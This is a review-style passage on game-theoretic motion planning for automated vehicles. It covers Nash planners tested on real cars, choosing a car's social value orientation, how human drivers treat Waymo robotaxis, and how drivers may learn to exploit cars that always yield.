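In July 2026, Naidja and colleagues reported tests of a generalized Nash planner in an automated Renault Zoé. On a closed track near Versailles, the Zoé and a car with a human driver approached a junction without traffic lights from opposite directions, and both turned left. The game had only these two players. *GTP-UDrive* (Naidja, Revilloud and colleagues, 2024), which presented an earlier version of the planner, only simulated the encounter with the other driver and used the real car to check the shape of the planned turns.

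The 2026 planner searches for the pair of plans with the smallest total Nash gap, measured in units of cost rather than as a share of the cost. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate pairs move around the space of possible plans, each pulled towards the best point it has reached and the best point any of them has reached. The search took an average of 20 milliseconds with 50 possible plans per driver and 49 milliseconds with 160.

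The program estimates the gaps from a random sample of alternative plans, so it can report a total of zero even when a better plan exists outside the sample. The zeros that Naidja and colleagues list therefore do not prove that it found an exact equilibrium.

In one encounter on the track, the Zoé predicted after two seconds that the human driver would clear the junction first. It slowed to about 2 m/s, let the other car through and turned without stopping. In another, the human driver was still far away, so the Zoé slowed to 3.5 m/s for the turn and went first.

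Both turns were smooth and free of collisions, but neither was a hard test of the game because one driver was clearly ahead each time. Naidja and colleagues did not compare the game with a simpler planner, and one that only forecast the human driver's path might have done the same. Naidja and colleagues also note that the search becomes much larger with more than two players.

*Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner tested on WATonoBus, an electric shuttle at the University of Waterloo with a top speed of 20 km/h. At each step, every road user can continue straight or turn slightly to either side. The planner lists all the combinations and checks whether each one is a Nash equilibrium, as one can do with the four cells of the merge game.

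The test took place on a rainy day on the university's ring road. As the shuttle approached its stop, a parked car with a human driver pulled out. The shuttle moved left, passed the car and returned to its route. The shuttle's sensors placed the other car's centre near that car's rear at one moment and near its front left corner at another. An error of that size could matter a great deal in a closer encounter.

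The game in this planner determines only which way each road user steers. A separate rule sets the shuttle's speed. It calculates where the shuttle's path would cross that of the nearest road user, assuming that road user keeps a constant speed, and slows or speeds up the shuttle if the two would come too close. The test is therefore evidence that a game can be used to choose a path around another car in real time, but the game did not determine who went first. Panahandeh and colleagues acknowledge that some situations have no equilibrium among the listed options, and they leave this problem to later work.

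They measured computing time in a simulated crossing with the automated vehicle, another car and a pedestrian. Over ten runs of about five seconds each, their planner took an average of 1.01 seconds to compute the whole encounter, compared with 46 seconds for a planner based on repeated best responses and 178 seconds for one based on linear-quadratic approximations. With two more pedestrians, their planner took 3 seconds. Differences in implementation probably explain part of the gap, because Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had solved a similar crossing with linear-quadratic approximations in under a quarter of a second.

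### Choosing the car's own SVO

The software has to estimate the other drivers' angles, but the car's own angle is up to its designers. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set it, or that it could change with the situation, making the car more competitive during a merge. They also see a case for making the car prosocial, since prosocial people tend to be fairer and more cooperative.

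The merge game shows what this choice does. If the through driver goes with probability *q*, an egoistic merging car should go as long as *q* is below 23%. With other angles, the car also counts the through driver's reward, and the threshold becomes

*q* = (3 + tan *φ*) / (13 + 13 tan *φ*)

| Car's own angle | The car goes if the other driver's chance of going is below |
|---|---|
| Altruistic (90°) | 8% |
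| Prosocial (45°) | 15% |
| Egoistic (0°) | 23% |
| Slightly competitive (−20°) | 32% |
| Competitive (−45°) | Any value: the car always goes |

A fully competitive car maximizes only the difference between its own payoff and the other driver's. A crash gives each of them −10, so the difference is zero, while waiting as the other driver goes puts the car 2 behind. The car therefore goes even when it is certain to meet a driver who will go too, so collision avoidance should not depend on the SVO formula. Schwarting and colleagues make it a separate constraint that every plan must satisfy. But the constraint applies to predicted paths, so it offers little protection if the car wrongly predicts that someone will yield.

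They found that merging drivers are more competitive. If those drivers push in because they are running out of road, the designers should put that urgency into the car's own reward rather than give the car a negative angle on ramps to match them. A negative angle would make the car place a negative value on the other driver's safety and comfort.

A deferential car can also wait unnecessarily. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* reports another test without human drivers, in which one car approached the crossing and then braked unexpectedly. The other car had already stopped to let it pass. This second car stayed stopped when it played the follower or a simultaneous game, and went ahead only when it played the leader. Even as the leader, it still gave way in this test to a car that held its speed.

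The formula can also make a car help one driver while delaying others by more in total. Suppose that letting someone merge delays the car by 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 5. A prosocial car makes room. But if four cars are following closely and each also loses 2 seconds, making room causes 10 seconds of delay to save 5. Buckman and colleagues give each pair of drivers its own angle, which would let designers include the cars behind. They made their ambulance egoistic towards everyone, which is easier to defend for an ambulance than for a private car.

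*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared courtesy strategies for automated cars in the SUMO traffic simulator. In moderate and heavy traffic, egoistic cars got through faster than altruistic ones but less safely. Courtesy could also benefit the courteous car, particularly in heavy traffic. The simulation did not include people who might learn to exploit a courteous car. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* notes that drivers who are too conservative or too aggressive can annoy others or be misunderstood.

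The angle is only one of the settings that make a car assertive. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, a vehicle loses 100 points in a collision and a pedestrian loses 150, which makes the vehicle bolder. The order of updates in Bayesian iterated best response has a similar effect. The others adapt to the car when it updates first, whereas updating last makes the car adapt to them and lowers its benchmark score considerably. A car with a prosocial angle could therefore still be pushy if it always updates first.

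## Where the models fail when automated and human-driven cars meet

Nearly all the rewards described so far come from recordings of people driving among other people. A self-driving car uses these rewards to predict how people will drive around it, which works only if drivers want and expect the same things whatever kind of car they meet.

Researchers can now check this on public roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten US cities, and Baidu was running one in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Waymo has also published recordings from its cars that show people driving near an automated car and near one another on the same roads.

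### Following an automated car

In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He compared 264 cases from the Waymo recordings in which a person followed an automated car with 1,376 in which a person followed a human-driven one. They sorted most of the drivers into an aggressive and a non-aggressive group and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group. At speeds of 12 to 16 m/s, non-aggressive drivers preferred to stay 22 to 28 metres behind an automated car and 14 to 20 metres behind a human-driven one. A game calibrated only on human traffic would therefore predict that these drivers follow an automated car about eight metres more closely than they prefer to.

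The recorded distances differ much less. The table gives the average time headway, roughly the time a driver needs to cover the distance to the car ahead. The last row combines the two groups, weighted by number of drivers.

| | Behind an automated car | Behind a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive drivers | 2.75 s (89 drivers) | 2.69 s (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive drivers | 2.24 s (112 drivers) | 1.98 s (358 drivers) |
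| Both groups | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

Each group of drivers kept a longer headway behind automated cars, but the combined averages are almost identical because 56% of the drivers behind automated cars were in the aggressive group, compared with 29% behind human-driven cars. Wen and colleagues sorted the two sets of drivers separately, so "aggressive" may not mean the same thing in both.

Other researchers have found shorter headways behind automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such studies, along with a critique of findings that rely on automated cars' own recordings, such as the Waymo data. An automated car records only the traffic around itself, the drivers it meets may not be typical, and it drives differently from the human-driven cars in the comparison. If it pulls away more gently, for example, the driver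 behind may keep a different distance even with the same preferences.

### Cutting in front of one

Lane changes match the merging games more closely. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of a nearby human-driven car. They measured the gap from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of the car behind it.

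| | In front of the automated car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9% | 14% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers typically left about two metres less in front of the automated car, but they left very small gaps less often. The difference was nearly as large in cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

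When a car enters the lane ahead of a slower automated car, the gap between them grows. In 91% of the cases with an automated car, the gap was not shrinking when the other car entered the lane. This counts against Alhuraish and colleagues' interpretation of the larger speed advantage as a sign that drivers close in on the automated car quickly and expect it to make room. A driver who is pulling away faster can also safely accept a smaller gap, and the comparison at similar speeds does not adjust for this.

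The measurements are also inconsistent. The reported median of the smallest distance during a lane change is 12.1 metres, well above the 7.6-metre median gap at entry, even though the smallest distance cannot exceed the distance at any moment of the lane change. The two-metre difference is therefore only tentative evidence that people treat automated cars differently. The researchers propose that automated cars add at least two metres to their safety margin when a car in the next lane might cut in, but did not test this. A larger margin would also leave more space in front of the car, which might lead more drivers to cut in.

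In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset, and their counts suggest the opposite. They used a clustering program to divide the lane-changing drivers into two groups, based on measures such as the manoeuvre's duration and the car's sideways speed, and called the smoother group cooperative. By this definition, people cooperated in 61% of lane changes in front of an automated car and 57% of those in front of a human-driven car. The drivers behind them also cooperated more with automated cars, in 32% of cases compared with 25%.

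These labels are imprecise. The drivers labelled cooperative in the following position were the ones who slowed down, by an average of 5 m/s, so a driver who brakes because another car has cut in dangerously would get the same label as one who brakes to be helpful. Chung and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of a method, because the recordings contain errors.

Their method recalibrates the model on mixed traffic, which is the most direct remedy for the missing data. They fitted a quantal response equilibrium with separate payoffs for people facing automated cars and people facing other human drivers. In one situation, a person changing lanes in front of an uncooperative human driver gets a payoff of 0 for being uncooperative too and −0.14 for cooperating. If the uncooperative car behind is automated, cooperating is better, with a payoff of 0.12 instead of 0. A model with a single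 set of payoffs for both opponents could not reproduce this reversal.

The model predicted the total number of cooperative drivers almost exactly in lane changes held out from the fitting, but it was only moderately good at predicting individual outcomes. The researchers compared it with a version that ignored the traffic situation, but not with one that used the same payoffs for both kinds of opponent, so they have not shown that separate payoffs improve the forecasts. They also had only 533 lane changes by automated cars from which to estimate 72 payoff weights. Recalibrating the model on new recordings would not show how drivers behave in near-collisions unless those recordings contained more close encounters than the old ones.

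### Junctions, and studies that found no difference

In the GATEway project, the British transport research organisation TRL had people pull out into traffic in a driving simulator. The gaps they accepted in front of automated and human-driven cars did not differ significantly. In an overtaking task, they usually waited for an approaching car of either kind to pass. But they pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles* quotes an explanation that only a few participants did this, and that some of them said they felt more confident pulling out in front of an automated car.

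A Dutch field test with 18 drivers, which Chung and colleagues summarise, did find that people accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that appeared to be automated but was driven by a hidden person. Both studies were set up by researchers, and neither shows what people do after months of sharing the road with robotaxis.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) compares simulated merges between two people with merges between a person and an automated car. Collisions were more frequent with the automated car, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, drivers needed more time to understand what the automated car was doing, and they felt safe less often afterwards.

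Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues found that people at all-way-stop junctions in Waymo and Lyft recordings behaved more consistently with automated cars than with one another, which should make them easier to predict. The automated cars also kept larger safety margins, but the researchers warn that such caution can create situations human drivers do not expect. Waymo's and Lyft's cars differed noticeably, so rewards fitted to encounters with one company's cars may not apply to another's.

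Some of the disagreement between studies may come from what drivers believe about automated cars, and most driving games have no term for such beliefs. In one field experiment reviewed by Chung and colleagues, people changed their behaviour only when they could see that a car was automated. In another, described by Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, only people who trusted the technology followed more closely. People in the keyboard experiment of Geary and colleagues also merged differently depending on what they had heard about the car.

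### If the car always yields, the best response is to go

The merge game shows what drivers gain from knowing that a car is cautious. If the merging car always waits, the through driver gets 2 for going and −1 for waiting, so going is the best response every time. The car gets 0 and stays on the ramp for as long as the traffic lasts. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so a game can predict that drivers will exploit the car, but only if the modeller knows that they expect it to wait. The modeller cannot learn that from recordings of human traffic.

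The car can change the driver's best response by going some of the time. By the earlier calculation, it has to go more than about 23% of the time, or about 3% if the driver loses 100 instead of 10 in a crash. Alhuraish and colleagues raise the possibility of making automated cars slightly less predictable for this reason.

A hard safety constraint undermines that strategy. Suppose the car sometimes starts to go but always brakes in time if the through driver keeps coming. A driver who goes then loses a little time at worst and might get 1 instead of −10. The through driver's rewards become:

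| | Car starts to go, brakes if necessary | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Through driver goes** | 1 | 2 |
| **Through driver waits** | 0 | −1 |

Going is now the driver's better choice whatever the car does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Millard-Ball that reached the same conclusion about cars that always yield. The constraint still prevents crashes and is worth keeping, but an informed driver has less reason to give way the more reliably it works.

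To test how people respond to automated cars, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, put 50 New York drivers in a virtual-reality simulator, where each met an automated car at 12 junctions with yield signs. The car matched the person's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. It then followed one of three policies: always yield, never yield, or decide with a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

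Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed the same trials. Their counts give the share in which the person crossed first:

| Car's behaviour | Car had right of way | Person had right of way | Right of way unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Trained on people | 45% | 69% | 60% |
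| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 6% |

When the car always yielded, people usually went first even if the car had priority. That fits the prediction, but it isn't evidence that they had learned to exploit the car, because the car slowed down visibly and most people would probably also go ahead of a human driver who did that. Each person met each version of the car only four times, mixed in with the other versions, so they had little chance to learn what to expect. In about a quarter of the trials with the yielding car, the person hesitated long enough for the car to cross first.

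Broaddus and colleagues also fitted a response map for each version of the self-driving car, a formula that uses both cars' recent positions to predict how hard the person accelerates or brakes. Like a best response in a game, the map describes how the person reacts to the car, but it doesn't assume that the person maximises anything. In one scenario where the self-driving car crossed first, people braked for the yielding car and the human-trained one, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded because it was soon out of the way. A response map fitted to one version of the car would therefore be wrong for another.

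The researchers report squared errors below 1 for every map, on a scale where full braking is −1 and full acceleration is 1. Staying below 1 is weak evidence of a good fit, because always predicting neither acceleration nor braking would never give a squared error above 1 either. However, most of the errors were well below 1.

Yang and colleagues found that the human-trained car caused less hesitation and stress than the other two. Training on human driving is the best-tested remedy for excessive caution, because real people reacted to the car as it moved. The human-trained car also respected priority more than the always-yielding car did, since people went first much less often when it had the right of way. But the tests involved only two cars, at low speed and with no danger, and a policy copied from human drivers would also copy some of their mistakes.

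*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a more confrontational remedy. In an online game, a participant and a virtual self-driving car meet at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and the participant earns more by crossing sooner. A car that is always cautious has to yield to a bully even when it has priority. The proposed car can instead switch to a punishing policy if the participant behaved badly in earlier rounds.

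Punishment works only if people expect to meet the car again. In the merge game, a driver who pushes in gets 2 instead of the 0 they would get by giving way. If the car then lowers that driver's payoff by 1 in each later encounter, the driver must expect more than two of these encounters before giving way becomes the better choice. Strangers on a highway seldom meet again. A company's cars could share a record of bad drivers, but this would raise privacy problems, and deliberately delaying one driver would also delay everyone behind them.

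### Deployment changes the drivers

Drivers can learn how a robotaxi fleet behaves much faster than they can learn how other people drive. Seeing one person give way reveals little about the next person, but thousands of robotaxis may run the same software, so what a driver learns from one applies to all of them.

Suppose drivers in the through lane go 20% of the time when a human driver wants to merge. This is just below the 23% threshold, so an automated car calibrated on human traffic should go, with an expected reward of −0.4 instead of −0.8 for waiting. If through-lane drivers expect automated cars to give way, and therefore go 40% of the time against them, the expected reward is −2.8 for going and −0.6 for waiting. A planner that still uses the 20% figure will go when it should wait.

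New recordings would show the change, and a recalibrated car would wait. But drivers who see it wait have even more reason to go. Once they all go, the next recordings will show that waiting is the car's best response. Each calibration would be accurate when it was made, but the car would still end up in the equilibrium where it always gives way.

An assertive car can also become less effective as human drivers learn how it behaves. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that nudges into a person's lane to make them slow down. This works the first few times, but later the person may speed up to pass the car or block it. Sagheb and colleagues argue that earlier planners, including those of Sadigh, Fisac, Schwarting and their colleagues, assume that a person always responds to the same manoeuvre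 in the same way. Updating the estimate of a driver's social value orientation during one merge does not solve this, because the planner still does not account for how its behaviour will affect the driver's responses in later encounters.

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy treats the person's strategy as a hidden state that the car's actions can change. The car keeps several possible models of how the person adapts, updates their probabilities after each encounter, and chooses actions with later encounters in mind. They tested it with 20 people who drove a simulated car beside an automated one. Over more than 25 encounters, the car kept its influence better than cars using existing methods.

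That is good evidence that people adapt and that a planner can allow for it. But the method counts a change in the person's behaviour as a success when it increases the car's own reward, so the designers must ensure that this reward includes the other driver's interests. A robotaxi can also rarely detect whether it has met a particular driver before, so it would have to model what the local population has learned.

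Chung and colleagues predict that cooperation will increase. They simulated 400 vehicles on a grid, each using one of two strategies, always cooperating or never cooperating. The vehicles played lane-changing games with their neighbours, using the payoffs fitted to the Waymo recordings. They sometimes copied the strategy of a neighbour of the same type, and were more likely to copy neighbours with higher scores. Cooperation increased over time whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the vehicles were automated.

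However, exploitation would mean cooperating with people but pushing in front of automated cars, and no driver in this simulation could do that. The payoffs also stayed fixed, and the researchers had to assume those for encounters between two automated cars because the recordings contain no such encounters. The result shows that cooperation can spread under these rules, but it does not rule out exploitation on real roads.

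Introducing a remedy can also create new risks. If drivers are used to cars that always yield, and an overnight software update makes those cars more assertive, neither side may yield. Changing the fleet gradually, or having cars move assertively only when others have time to see and respond, gives drivers time to adjust. Road Safety GB quotes the GATEway researchers as saying that behaviour could change as people meet more automated cars, but that more evidence is needed.

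### Signals and people outside the game

In most of the trajectory games described so far, the program represents each driver by a position, a heading and a speed. A driver who waves a merging car in and one who keeps both hands on the wheel therefore look identical to the program until one of them slows down. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained about how robotaxis handle such signals. One listed flashing headlights to say thank you, a brief honk after merging and a short warning on blind curves. Another said that human drivers prepare to move when they see the brake lights ahead go off. Participants also described other vehicles cutting in while a robotaxi hesitated, which could stop it from moving at all.

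These are passengers' impressions, and they do not show how often such problems occur. A 2023 video analysis by Brown and colleagues, which Broaddus and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. It documents self-driving cars that failed to yield when they should have, and others that failed to proceed when someone yielded to them. The second failure matches the cell of the merge game in which both drivers wait, but any planner can hesitate, so this hesitation is not evidence that the cars were using game theory.

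Adding signals to the game would require recordings that include them. A car's own cameras could record brake lights and flashing headlights, but the software would still have to learn what they mean. A flash can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming through", depending on the place and the situation.

Leaving road users out of the game can cause a more dangerous mistake. Suppose that out of 100 through drivers, 30 slow down to yield to a merging car, and 14 of the other 70 slow down for a different reason, such as a pedestrian or cyclist whom the merging car cannot see. A game that contains only the two cars treats all 44 as yielding, but 14 of them, or 32%, will go once the road is clear. That is above the 23% threshold, so the merging car should wait.

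The car could allow for this by assuming that a road user might be hidden wherever its view is blocked. It could also wait for a second sign of yielding, such as a gap that keeps growing. Either approach would delay the car. The intersection game of Khakpour and colleagues does not solve this problem, because its interaction terms cover other cars but not pedestrians.

Limiting the game to a few cars causes similar errors. Lin and Tian note that researchers typically model a merge as a game between the automated car and one nearby human driver. In that game, the conflict ends once the driver yields. On a real road, a third driver may take the gap, or the yielding driver may speed up again because someone is following too closely. Choosing which cars to include is even harder at roundabouts, because the cars that matter change as traffic enters and leaves.

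Adding players increases the computation and the number of possible passing orders. Learned predictors can forecast many road users at once, and *Driving is a Game* uses such forecasts as the starting point for its game. But a predictor can only learn reactions that its training data contain. A network trained on nuPlan would learn how people respond to a test car with a person at the wheel, so it would not supply the missing evidence on how they respond to automated cars.

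Rahmani and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey of traffic models that popular simulators usually move the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying recordings. Neither kind of simulated driver learns that an automated car is cautious and starts pushing in front of it. A planner can therefore do well in thousands of simulated merges without being tested against the behaviour its deployment might cause.

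Robust planning deals with all these gaps by choosing an action that remains acceptable even if the human model is wrong. Sarkar and colleagues proposed such a planner, and in a simulation by Fisac and colleagues, the car stopped trying to overtake when confidence in its human model was low. Holding back is safe in a single encounter, but if a car does it every time, drivers can learn that it will always give way.
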